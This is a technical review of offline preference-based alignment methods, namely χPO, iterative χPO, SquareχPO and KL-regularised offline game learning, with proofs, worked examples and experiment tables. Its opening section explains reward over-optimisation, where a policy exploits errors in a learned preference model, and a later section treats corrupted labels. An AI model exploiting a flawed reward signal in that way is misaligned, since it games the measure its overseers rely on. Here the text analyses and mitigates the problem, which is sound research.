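A learned preference model is most accurate for responses like those in its training data. Training a policy against it shifts the policy towards other responses, where the model may be badly wrong. The policy's measured quality then keeps rising while its true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Ye and colleagues describe how this happens in a preference game. Strong optimisation finds the responses that the model overrates, as the greedy rule did with actions in the bandit. Suppose there are 100 rare responses, each of which people prefer to the usual ones only 30% of the time, and each appears in three comparisons. The chance that at least one wins all three is about 94%. If the learner treats the observed win rates as the true ones, the policy that always gives this response beats every rival under the learned model,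 but under the true preferences it loses 70% of comparisons with the usual responses.

Huang and colleagues ask whether over-optimisation happens because the data contain too little information or because existing algorithms use it badly. They find that when preferences come from scores, a better algorithm can avoid the problem using single-policy coverage, but for general preferences, single-policy coverage is not enough for any algorithm.

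### Why a chi-squared penalty works

With scores, the usual approach is to maximise the estimated score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new policy's responses. Huang and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence instead. Up to constants, it is the average ratio itself,

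$$C(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right],$$

which is also a coverage coefficient. It uses the average ratio where the coefficient in the first section used the largest one, so it is never larger.

The chi-squared penalty works because it limits how much errors on the data can matter elsewhere. Comparisons identify scores only up to a constant, so measure every score relative to its average under the reference policy. Let $R(\pi)$ be the true average score of $\pi$ on this scale and $\hat R(\pi)$ the estimate. Let $g(x,a)$ be the error in the estimated score of a response, and $\varepsilon^2$ the average of $g^2$ over the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

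$$
\left|\hat R(\pi)-R(\pi)\right|=\left|\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,g\right]\right|\le\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}.
$$

For any penalty weight $\beta>0$, the quantity $\beta C(\pi)+\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$ is at least $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$, because the difference is a perfect square. Therefore

$$L(\pi)=\hat R(\pi)-\beta C(\pi)-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

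is a valid lower bound on $R(\pi)$ for every policy at once. The last term is the same for all policies, so maximising the estimated score minus $\beta C(\pi)$ means choosing the policy with the highest lower bound. This is pessimism, and the bandit argument from the first section applies. For any comparator $\pi^\dagger$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$
\begin{aligned}
R(\pi^\dagger)-R(\hat\pi)&\le R(\pi^\dagger)-L(\pi^\dagger)\\
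&\le\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^\dagger)}+\beta C(\pi^\dagger)+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.
\end{aligned}
$$

With $\beta=\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{C(\pi^\dagger)})$ the right-hand side is $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^\dagger)}$. The bound depends on how well the data cover the comparator and not on any other policy.

The best weight depends on the comparator's coverage, which the learner may not know. Setting $\beta=\varepsilon/2$ doesn't require knowing the coverage and gives a loss of at most $2\varepsilon C(\pi^\dagger)$ for all comparators at once. For a comparator with a coefficient of 16, the bound is $32\varepsilon$, compared with $8\varepsilon$ under the best weight. A better weight exists that would recover the square root for every comparator, but Huang and colleagues don't know how to find it from data.

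### Why a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty grows too slowly to give such a lower bound. For example, a policy that chooses one response with a reference probability of one in a million half the time, and otherwise follows the reference policy, has a coverage coefficient of about 250,000. The error in its estimated score can therefore be as large as $500\varepsilon$ (or the whole range of scores, if that is smaller), but its KL divergence is only about 6. If the reference probability is one in a trillion, the possible error is a thousand times larger, but the KL divergence only about doubles.

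The two penalties also differ in how much they let the policy raise a response's probability. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.05$, a response can become up to $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times as likely as before under a KL penalty, but at most 11 times as likely under a penalty of $\beta C(\pi)$.

Huang and colleagues prove that this matters with an example of two equally common prompts. For the first prompt, the reference policy gives a standard response half the time, and this response scores 0.5. Two rare responses have a probability of $1/(2n)$ each, where $n$ is the number of records. One scores 1 and the other 0, and the learner knows this but not which is which. All other responses score 0. In about 37% of datasets, neither rare response appears for this prompt, so the learner has to guess.

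If the guess is wrong, then with $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.05$, the KL policy gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time and loses 0.48 compared with always giving the standard one. The chi-squared policy gives the rare response 0.35% of the time and loses 0.002.

A larger KL weight would reduce the loss here, to 0.03 at $\beta=0.145$, but it is not a general remedy, as the second prompt shows. The standard response to that prompt is only 0.05 better than the alternatives when $n=1{,}000$, and it appears half the time. At $\beta=0.145$ the KL policy gives this response only 59% of the time, even though the data are ample. The table shows the average loss over both prompts at the best weight for each penalty.

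| Records | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 0.000005 |

As $n$ grows, the rare responses in the example become rarer and the small advantage shrinks. Huang and colleagues prove that the KL loss in this family of examples falls no faster than $1/\log n$, whereas their method guarantees $1/\sqrt n$. Going from a thousand records to a million halves $1/\log n$ but divides $1/\sqrt n$ by about 32.

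### χPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method from 2023, trains the language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate score model. It relies on the fact that the policy with the best KL-penalised score satisfies

$$r(x,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}+Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt. In a comparison of two responses, $Z(x)$ cancels. DPO therefore puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry model in place of the scores and chooses the policy that makes the recorded labels most likely.

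The method of Huang and colleagues, χ²-Preference Optimization or χPO, replaces $\log z$ in this formula with

$$\phi(z)=z+\log z,\qquad z=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}.$$

The new term $z$ comes from the chi-squared penalty, and the logarithm comes from a small KL penalty. The method keeps the KL penalty because a chi-squared penalty alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, where the relation between scores and probabilities no longer holds. The KL penalty keeps every probability positive, and its weight does not affect the guarantee. The method also limits the size of the differences in $\phi$, but otherwise changes only one line of DPO.

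Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$ and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss relative to a comparator $\pi^\dagger$ is at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^\dagger)\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the range of the true scores, $\Pi$ is the set of policies the model can represent, and $V$ bounds the differences between the scores those policies imply. $\Pi$ must contain the best policy under the combined penalty. The exponential factor is about 22,000 when $R_{\max} = 5$. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which large score differences are hard to distinguish from labels because the better response wins 99.3% of comparisons at a difference of 5 and 99.8% at a difference of 6.

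The two-prompt example also explains why DPO training can lower the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses. For the first prompt with $\beta=0.05$, the worthless rare response takes 96% of the probability, so every response in the data becomes less likely. Three groups had proposed adding a term to DPO that rewards the policy for keeping the reference policy's responses likely. Huang and colleagues prove that this version fails on the same example, because the added term has the same value whichever rare response the learner favours. Earlier guarantees for this version assumed that the set of score functions was convex, which isn't true of neural networks.

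### The summarisation test

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia-1b, a model with one billion parameters. For 512 posts, GPT-4o judged the model's summaries against those in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, averaged over three training runs, with standard errors. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

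| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

With a weak penalty and four epochs, DPO almost never won, while χPO won about half the time. But the two methods' best results, both from one epoch at $\beta=0.05$, do not differ significantly. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is much less sensitive to bad settings, not that it produces better summaries when both methods are well tuned. Lower sensitivity is useful because an offline learner can't try several settings on real users and keep the best.

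The comparison has two weaknesses. χPO had two extra parameters, which Huang and colleagues chose by a small search, whereas DPO had none. The results at $\beta=0.005$ also did not use the theorem's penalty. For numerical stability, Huang and colleagues replaced $z$ in the formula with its fourth root, which gives a penalty between KL and chi-squared. They state that their proof extends to such penalties with a slower rate, but they don't write out the extension. Only the run with $\beta=0.05$ and two epochs used the full chi-squared term.

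The test is now mainly of historical interest because it covers one task and a very small model. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) later developed the method's theory for private and corrupted labels in *Square χPO*, discussed below.

### Without scores, covering the winner is not enough

When responses have scores, a learner that knows the best response is in the data can find it by comparing the recorded responses with one another. Two responses that tie have the same score, so they are equally good. Under general preferences, two responses can tie with each other but do very differently against a third. Huang and colleagues use this to prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for general preferences.

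Their proof uses two games with a single prompt and four responses, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. All comparisons among $a$, $b$ and $c$ are ties in both games. The games differ only in how these responses do against $d$:

| Response | Payoff against $d$ in game 1 | Payoff against $d$ in game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | −1 |
| $b$ | −1 | 0 |
| $c$ | 1 | −1 |

A payoff of 1 means that people always prefer the response to $d$, and −1 that they always prefer $d$. Always giving $a$ is a minimax winner in game 1, since $a$ never loses, and always giving $b$ is a minimax winner in game 2. The reference policy gives $a$ and $b$ half the time each, so both winners have a coverage coefficient of 2, even when the coefficient uses the largest ratio. In both games, the records contain only coin flips between $a$ and $b$. The proof also allows a reference policy that sometimes gives $c$, so that only comparisons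 with $d$ are missing.

Let $p_a$, $p_b$, $p_c$ and $p_d$ be the probabilities with which the learner's policy gives each response. Checking the four possible rivals in each game gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Gap}_1&=2\max\{0,\;p_d,\;p_b-p_c\},\\
\mathrm{Gap}_2&=2(p_a+p_c).
\end{aligned}
$$

The larger of $p_d$ and $p_b-p_c$ is at least their average, so

$$\mathrm{Gap}_1+\mathrm{Gap}_2\ge p_d+p_b-p_c+2p_a+2p_c=1+p_a\ge1.$$

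At least one of the gaps is therefore 0.5 or more. The policy that gives $b$ half the time, and $c$ and $d$ each a quarter of the time, has a gap of 0.5 in both games, so no larger lower bound is possible for this pair. Huang and colleagues state a bound of 1/8 because they use a general statistical inequality instead of adding the gaps directly.

A gap of 0.5 means that people would prefer some rival policy's responses 62.5% of the time. More comparisons of the same kind can't reduce the gap. Cui and Du's missing-payoff game has the same obstacle, but it would not have served as a proof here because in a preference game both players have the same options, every response ties with itself, and reversing a pair reverses the sign of its payoff. Huang and colleagues had to show that the obstacle remains despite these restrictions.

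### Self-play against a learned preference model

For general preferences, Huang and colleagues propose an iterative version of χPO. It first fits a preference function $\hat\ell$ to the recorded comparisons by least squares. Starting from the reference policy, it then repeats the following steps for $T$ rounds:

1. It draws a response $b_t$ from the current policy $\pi^t$ for each prompt.
2. It scores every other response $a$ by $\hat\ell(x,a,b_t)$, the learned model's estimate of how $a$ would do against $b_t$.
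3. It computes a new policy that does well on these scores, with one penalty for moving away from the reference policy and another for moving away from $\pi^t$. The first penalty combines chi-squared and KL, as in χPO.

The third step is a regression on $m$ pairs of unlabelled responses from the reference policy. It needs no new human labels, so the method is still offline. The output $\hat\pi$ is one of the $T$ policies, chosen at random.

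The random choice matters because preferences may be cyclic. In the example with A, B and C, a policy that always gives A would shift towards C, then towards B, then back to A. The last policy in such a sequence may be easy to beat even if the average is close to the minimax winner. For any rival $\pi'$, the learned payoff against the average is

$$
\hat\ell(\pi',\hat\pi)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\left[\hat\ell(\pi',\pi^t)-\hat\ell(\pi^t,\pi^t)\right],
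$$

because every policy ties with itself and the second term in each bracket is zero. The right-hand side is the amount by which $\pi'$ would have outscored the learner's own sequence of policies. The small, penalised updates keep this amount low for any rival close enough to the reference policy, so no such rival does much better than a tie against $\hat\pi$ under the learned model.

To carry this over to the true preferences, the proof has to bound the error of $\hat\ell$ when a rival plays against $\pi^t$. This error grows with the product of the two policies' coverage coefficients. The penalty limits the coefficient of $\pi^t$ but not the rival's, since the best rival could be any policy. The proof therefore considers only rivals covered to some level and adds a correction for this restriction.

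### The correction by coverage level

For a coverage level $C$, let $\Pi_C$ be the set of policies whose chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is at most $C$ for every prompt, which corresponds to a coverage coefficient of at most $1+2C$. Huang and colleagues define the correction as

$$
\mathrm{subopt}(\hat\pi,C)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ell(\pi,\hat\pi)-\max_{\pi\in\Pi_C}\ell(\pi,\hat\pi).
$$

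This is the payoff of the best response to the learned policy among all policies, minus that of the best response among policies covered to level $C$. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the duality gap of $\hat\pi$ is at most a constant times

$$
\min_{C\ge1}\left\{\mathrm{subopt}(\hat\pi,C)+\kappa C\right\},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\log(|\mathcal L||\Pi|/\delta)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{V\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\sqrt m}.
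$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the set of preference functions the learner considers, which must contain the true one, and $V$ limits the implied scores as before. The method can generate as many unlabelled pairs as the budget allows, so the term with $m$ can be made small without further labelling. The statistical term $\kappa C$ is proportional to $C$ rather than $\sqrt{C}$ because one penalty weight has to work for every coverage level, as in χPO when the comparator's coverage is unknown.

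Consider a response D with a reference probability of 0.001, which people prefer to the learned policy's responses 70% of the time. Its payoff against the learned policy is 0.4, and every other response ties. If the statistical term is $0.001C$, the trade-off looks like this:

| Coverage level $C$ | Highest probability of D in $\Pi_C$ | Correction | Statistical term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.001 | 0.38 |
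| 10 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| 80 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best level here is about 80. With a hundred times as much data, the statistical term is a tenth as large, the best level is 500, and the sum falls to 0.05. The bound holds for every level at once, so the learner doesn't have to choose $C$.

The correction has the same name and purpose as the one in the 2023 bound for Markov games, but it measures something different.

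| | 2023 correction | 2024 correction |
|---|---|---|
| Best deviation is compared with | any chosen alternative | the best policy covered to level $C$ |
| The opponent plays | the comparator, usually an equilibrium | the learned policy |
| Values used | upper confidence bounds | true preferences |
| Computable from the data | yes, for a given comparator | no |

The learner can't compute the 2024 correction because it depends on the true preferences between the learned policy and rivals that the data barely cover. The learner could substitute $\hat\ell$, but $\hat\ell$ is least reliable for those comparisons. However, the 2024 correction is always a real loss, which isn't guaranteed for the 2023 correction.

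The 2024 bound is also hard to use before training because it depends on the learned policy $\hat\pi$, which isn't known yet. A guarantee that doesn't depend on $\hat\pi$ requires the data to cover a nearly best response to every policy the method might produce. The two games in the impossibility proof violate this condition. If the learner always gives $a$ and game 2 is the true one, the best rival always gives $d$ and gets a payoff of 1. The reference policy never gives $d$, so no set $\Pi_C$ contains this rival. The covered policies only tie, so the correction is 1 for every $C$.

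Huang and colleagues also derive a simpler bound from unilateral coverage, with a coefficient $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$ in place of $C$ and no correction. For each policy played against the minimax winner, this coefficient compares the probability of a pair of responses with its probability under the reference policy. At least one response is no less likely under the minimax winner than under the reference policy, so $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$ is at least the largest ratio $\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)$ over all policies in $\Pi$. Unilateral coverage therefore implies that the data cover every policy the model can represent, which is a very strong condition in this setting. The main advantage of the bound with the correction is that it does not require this.

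### Pessimism about the preference model

Ye and colleagues had earlier taken a more direct approach. Their offline method, Pessimistic Equilibrium Learning from Human Feedback, finds the preference function $\hat P$ that makes the labels most likely. It then keeps every function $P$ in a given class $\mathcal P$ that nearly agrees with $\hat P$ on the recorded comparisons:

$$
\sum_{i=1}^n\left(P(x_i,a_i,b_i)-\hat P(x_i,a_i,b_i)\right)^2\le\log\frac{|\mathcal P|}{\delta}.
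$$

The method scores each candidate policy by the lowest value it could have against any rival under any remaining preference function, then chooses the policy with the highest score. In the example with 100 rare responses, three wins would not rule out a preference function under which the lucky response usually loses, so those wins would not lead the method to favour it.

Their goal also differs from that of Huang and colleagues. Both the policy and its rival pay a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the penalty is part of the game they want to solve. With $\pi^*$ as the equilibrium of this penalised game, the learned policy's exploitability is at most

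$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)\,\mathcal C(\pi^*)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The coefficient $\mathcal C(\pi^*)$ measures how well the data cover $\pi^*$ against every possible rival. It compares errors in predicted preferences instead of frequencies, so it can be finite even for responses missing from the data, if the class $\mathcal P$ is restrictive enough. For a million candidate functions, a 5% risk of error and a coefficient of 1, an exploitability of 0.05 requires about 215,000 comparisons.

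Because the game is symmetric, covering one side is enough. If both players use the learned policy, the duality gap is at most twice its exploitability. For every candidate policy, the method has to search for the worst rival and the worst preference function together, which Huang and colleagues consider computationally impractical. Each step of iterative χPO, by contrast, is an ordinary regression.

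Ye and colleagues also doubt that language-model data provide enough coverage. They cite an earlier experiment in which the average ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the original policy's exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between Gemma models with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters, one of which was to supply data for aligning the other. The logarithm of $C(\pi)$ is at least the KL divergence of $\pi$ from the data source, so a divergence of 456 in that direction would mean a coefficient of at least $10^{198}$. Ye and colleagues therefore turn to collecting new comparisons during training.

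These figures also limit what χPO can guarantee. A comparator with a coefficient of 100 can have a KL divergence from the reference policy of at most 4.6 over the whole response, which is very little for a long text. Some useful comparators stay within this limit. For example, a policy that draws 16 responses from the reference policy and keeps the best one has a coefficient of at most 16. But the theory doesn't show that offline training can safely move a model far from the policy that generated its data.

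### Private and corrupted labels

χPO assumes that the labels are honest and that the learner may see them as they are. Zhou and colleagues drop both assumptions in a variant called SquareχPO. It keeps the penalty but changes how the method measures fit to the labels. DPO and χPO use the logarithm of the predicted probability, so a single false label can cost an unlimited amount if the model was confident. SquareχPO uses the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which is never more than 1.

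To protect the people who supply labels, the data collector can flip each label at random before the learner sees it. With a privacy parameter $\epsilon$, the true label survives with probability $e^\epsilon/(1+e^\epsilon)$. This is 73% for $\epsilon=1$ and 52.5% for $\epsilon=0.1$, which gives stronger privacy. If labels are coded as 1 and −1, the flipping divides their average by

$$c(\epsilon)=\frac{e^\epsilon+1}{e^\epsilon-1}.$$

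SquareχPO multiplies the private labels by $c(\epsilon)$, which restores the correct average but also magnifies the noise. For this form of privacy, Zhou and colleagues prove the best possible rate while requiring only single-policy coverage. Earlier results of this kind applied mainly to linear models. Another version of the method also protects prompts and responses.

For corruption, they assume that a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels comes from an arbitrary unknown source. This attacker is weaker than the one Nika and colleagues consider, who can also change the recorded plays. SquareχPO can handle privacy and corruption together, but its guarantee depends on whether the corruption happens before or after the random flipping that protects privacy. Suppose 1% of labels are corrupt and $\epsilon=0.1$, so $c(\epsilon)$ is about 20. If the corruption happens first, the flipping weakens true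 and false labels equally, and rescaling restores both, so the average label is off by at most 0.02. If the corruption happens afterwards, the learner multiplies the false labels by 20 even though the flipping never weakened them, and the average can be off by about 0.21. More data reduce the noise from the flipping but don't remove this error.

Zhou and colleagues also give an iterative version for general preferences, with guarantees like those of iterative χPO. Changing the loss makes the learned preference function less sensitive to bad labels, but it can't add comparisons with responses the reference policy never gives.

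## 2026: regularising towards a reference policy instead of penalising uncertainty

The alignment methods of Ye and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues guard against errors in the learned preferences, either by assuming the worst plausible preference function or by adding a chi-squared penalty. Four papers from April and May 2026 argue that a plain KL penalty is enough. Their methods estimate payoffs by least squares, use the estimates without adjusting them for uncertainty, and solve a game that penalises every player for moving away from a known reference policy.

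*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) studies two-player zero-sum games with a single step. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to games with several steps. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* allows any number of players with arbitrary payoffs. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) considers games in which a single function approximately tracks what each player gains by deviating. All four papers are theoretical, and Claire Chen and Yuheng Zhang co-authored each one.

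For two players, the regularised payoff is

$$
J(\mu,\nu)=V(\mu,\nu)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\nu_{\mathrm{ref}}),
$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty weight (the papers write $1/\eta$). The regularised gap, $\mathrm{Gap}_\beta$, is the duality gap with $J$ in place of $V$. The table gives the bounds on this gap without constants and logarithms. $C$ is each paper's own coverage coefficient, $H$ the number of steps and $m$ the number of players.

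| Game | Exact method | Data must cover | Bound | Practical method and its target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, one step | Equilibrium of the estimated game | Unilateral deviations from the regularised equilibrium | $(1/\beta+1/\beta^3)\,C/n$ | Self-play; the last policies approach the regularised equilibrium |
| Zero-sum, $H$ steps | ROSE | The same, at every step | $(H^5/\beta+H^9/\beta^3)\,C/n$ | SOS-MD; the last policies approach the regularised equilibrium |
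| General-sum, one step | GANE | Unilateral deviations from the reference policies | $m\,e^{m/\beta}\,C/(\beta n)$ | GAMD; average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium at the rate $1/\sqrt n$ |
| α-potential, one step | ROPE | Unilateral deviations from the reference policies | $m\,e^{(m-1)/\beta}\,C/(\beta n)$ | OPMD; a randomly chosen round approaches a Nash equilibrium, up to an error of $m\alpha$ |

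Halving a bound of $1/n$ takes only twice as much data, instead of four times as much for the earlier $1/\sqrt n$ bounds.

### Why the error is squared

In an ordinary matrix game, a tiny change in an estimate can make the best response jump from one action to another. With the penalty, it shifts gradually. The regularised best response to $\nu$ is

$$
\mu(a)\propto\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{V(a,\nu)/\beta}.
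$$

At $\beta=0.1$, raising an action's estimated payoff by 0.01 makes it about 10% more likely relative to the others. The penalty also makes each player's objective strictly curved, so the game has exactly one equilibrium, $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$.

Let $\hat V$ be the estimated payoff, $(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)$ its regularised equilibrium and $D=\hat V-V$ the error. Let $e$ be the largest error for any single action against an opponent who plays the true equilibrium. To see how far the equilibrium moves, write $d_\mu=\hat\mu-\mu^*$ and $d_\nu=\hat\nu-\nu^*$ for the changes in the players' probabilities. At each equilibrium, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of a player's policy to its reference equals the payoffs (with the sign reversed for the min player) plus a constant. Subtracting these conditions, multiplying by the changes and adding up both players' terms gives

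$$
\begin{aligned}
\beta\,(K_\mu+K_\nu)={}&\hat V(d_\mu,\hat\nu)-V(d_\mu,\nu^*)\\
&-\hat V(\hat\mu,d_\nu)+V(\mu^*,d_\nu)\\
={}&D(d_\mu,\nu^*)-D(\mu^*,d_\nu),
\end{aligned}
$$

where $K_\mu$ is the KL divergence between $\hat\mu$ and $\mu^*$ in both directions added together, and $K_\nu$ is the same for $\nu$. The second equality holds because $\hat V(d_\mu,d_\nu)$ appears twice with opposite signs, since one player's gain is the other's loss. Only errors on unilateral deviations from the true equilibrium remain.

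The right-hand side is at most $e(\|d_\mu\|_1+\|d_\nu\|_1)$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute changes in probability. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on KL divergence, the left-hand side is at least $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(\|d_\mu\|_1+\|d_\nu\|_1)^2$. Dividing gives

$$
\|d_\mu\|_1+\|d_\nu\|_1\le\frac{2e}{\beta}.
$$

A small payoff error therefore moves the equilibrium by at most a proportionate amount.

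The loss from this movement is smaller still, because near a smooth maximum a small mistake costs only its square. A player who uses $\mu$ when the regularised best response is $\mu^\dagger$ loses exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu^\dagger)$. For two policies of the exponential form above, this divergence is at most half the square of the largest difference between their exponents. With payoffs between −1 and 1, combining these facts gives

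$$
\mathrm{Gap}_\beta(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)\le\frac{e^2}{\beta}\left(1+\frac{2}{\beta}\right)^2,
$$

which has slightly smaller constants than the version in Zhang, Chen and Jiang. Least squares brings the average squared error on the data down to about $\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)/n$, where $\mathcal G$ is the set of payoff functions that the learner considers. Unilateral coverage carries this over to $e^2$ with a factor of $C$. A pessimistic method subtracts a margin about as large as $e$ itself, so its bound falls only as $1/\sqrt n$.

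For example, suppose two players each show heads or tails, and the max player wins 0.5 if the coins match and loses 0.5 otherwise. Both reference policies choose heads and tails with equal probability, and $\beta=0.5$. The equilibrium is the same equal mix, with or without the penalty. The learner knows three of the payoffs but overestimates the payoff for two heads.

| Error in that payoff | Regularised gap of the regularised solution | Ordinary gap of the regularised solution | Ordinary gap of the solution without a penalty |
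|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0012 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.000012 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |

Reducing the error tenfold makes the regularised gap about a hundred times smaller, but the ordinary gap only ten times smaller. With an error of 0.1, the min player shows heads 47.6% of the time, so an opponent who always shows tails wins 0.024 per round. In the regularised game, that opponent would incur a penalty of 0.35, which is more than the gain. The faster rate therefore depends on opponents also being penalised.

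### From the regularised gap to the ordinary gap

A real opponent may not have to pay anything for leaving the reference policy. Let $\mu^\circ$ and $\nu^\circ$ be the ordinary best responses to $\hat\nu$ and $\hat\mu$. By the definition of $J$,

$$
\begin{aligned}
V(\mu^\circ,\hat\nu)&\le\max_\mu J(\mu,\hat\nu)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^\circ\|\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\nu\|\nu_{\mathrm{ref}}),\\
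V(\hat\mu,\nu^\circ)&\ge\min_\nu J(\hat\mu,\nu)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\mu\|\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu^\circ\|\nu_{\mathrm{ref}}).
\end{aligned}
$$

Subtracting the second line from the first, and dropping the terms that can only help, gives

$$
\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)\le\mathrm{Gap}_\beta(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)+\beta L,\qquad
L=\mathrm{KL}(\mu^\circ\|\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\nu^\circ\|\nu_{\mathrm{ref}}).
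$$

If a best response always takes one action and the reference policy takes that action with probability $p$, the best response's divergence from the reference policy is $\log(1/p)$. This is 0.7 when $p$ is one half and 13.8 when $p$ is one in a million. With $\beta$ fixed, more data can't reduce the term $\beta L$.

To make the ordinary gap vanish, the learner has to lower $\beta$ as the dataset grows. If the statistical term were $C/(\beta n)$, the best choice would be $\beta=\sqrt{C/(Ln)}$, and the total would be $2\sqrt{CL/n}$, which is the usual square-root rate instead of the fast rate.

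The actual bound is worse because it also contains $C/(\beta^3n)$, which dominates when $\beta$ is small. The best $\beta$ is then proportional to $n^{-1/4}$, and so is the resulting bound on the ordinary gap. The pessimistic algorithms of 2022 still have a better guarantee for this gap, and they likewise need only unilateral coverage. Reducing their bound tenfold takes 100 times as much data, compared with 10,000 times here.

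The extra factor of $1/\beta^2$ comes from measuring errors against the true equilibrium, which may be some distance from the learned one. If the data cover every pair of actions well, one can measure errors directly against the learned opponent. The regularised gap is then at most $e_{\max}^2/\beta$, where $e_{\max}$ is the largest error on any pair, and balancing restores the square-root rate. Zhang, Chen and Jiang don't prove a lower bound that would show whether the cube is necessary under unilateral coverage.

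The preference cycle from the previous section shows both sides of the trade-off. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often. The minimax winner gives A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%.

| β | Regularised equilibrium (A, B, C) | Its ordinary gap with perfect data | Upper bound $\beta L$ | Statistical factor $1/\beta+1/\beta^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36%, 28%, 36% | 0.16 | 2.2 | 2 |
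| 0.1 | 21%, 20%, 59% | 0.087 | 0.22 | 1,010 |
| 0.01 | 11%, 28%, 61% | 0.008 | 0.022 | 1,000,100 |

A strong penalty makes learning easy but produces a policy that is easier to beat. Weakening the penalty enough to bring the target close to the minimax winner multiplies the statistical bound by a million.

If the regularised game is itself the goal, as it is for Ye and colleagues, the faster rate improves on their square-root bound for the same game, but the new bound is smaller only for large datasets. Ignoring constants, the number of records must exceed the product of $(1/\beta+1/\beta^3)^2$, the coverage coefficient and the logarithm. The first factor is 4 at $\beta=1$ and about a million at $\beta=0.1$.

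These results are also consistent with Huang and colleagues' proof that a KL penalty can fail even with single-policy coverage, because that proof measures the loss in true scores, excluding the penalty. The proof also relies on rare responses that become rarer as the dataset grows, so a coefficient $C$ covering every deviation would grow in proportion to $n$, and $C/n$ would not shrink.

### Several steps and a restrictive condition

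Chen and colleagues' method for Markov games, Regularized Offline Sequential Equilibrium (ROSE), works backwards like Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration but without margins of error. At each step it fits a function to the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the next state. It then solves a regularised matrix game in each state and uses the game's value as the state's estimated value.

Their theorem has a side condition on the penalty. After rearrangement, it reads

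$$
\frac1\beta+\log\frac1\alpha\le\frac1{4H^2},
$$

where $\alpha$ here is the smallest positive probability in the reference policies. If a reference policy ever mixes two actions, $\alpha$ is at most one half and the logarithm is at least 0.69. The right-hand side is never more than 0.25, so the condition fails for every $\beta$. It can hold only if the reference policies are deterministic, and the KL penalty then rules out every other policy, which leaves nothing to learn. Chen and colleagues say that their definition of $\alpha$ allows arbitrary reference policies and that the bound depends on it only logarithmically, but their condition excludes all the interesting cases.

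The logarithm comes from a crude bound on the size of the penalties. In the one-step paper, Zhang, Chen and Jiang show that at equilibrium no log-ratio between a policy and its reference exceeds $2/\beta$, whatever the smallest probability is. A similar argument might remove the logarithm here.

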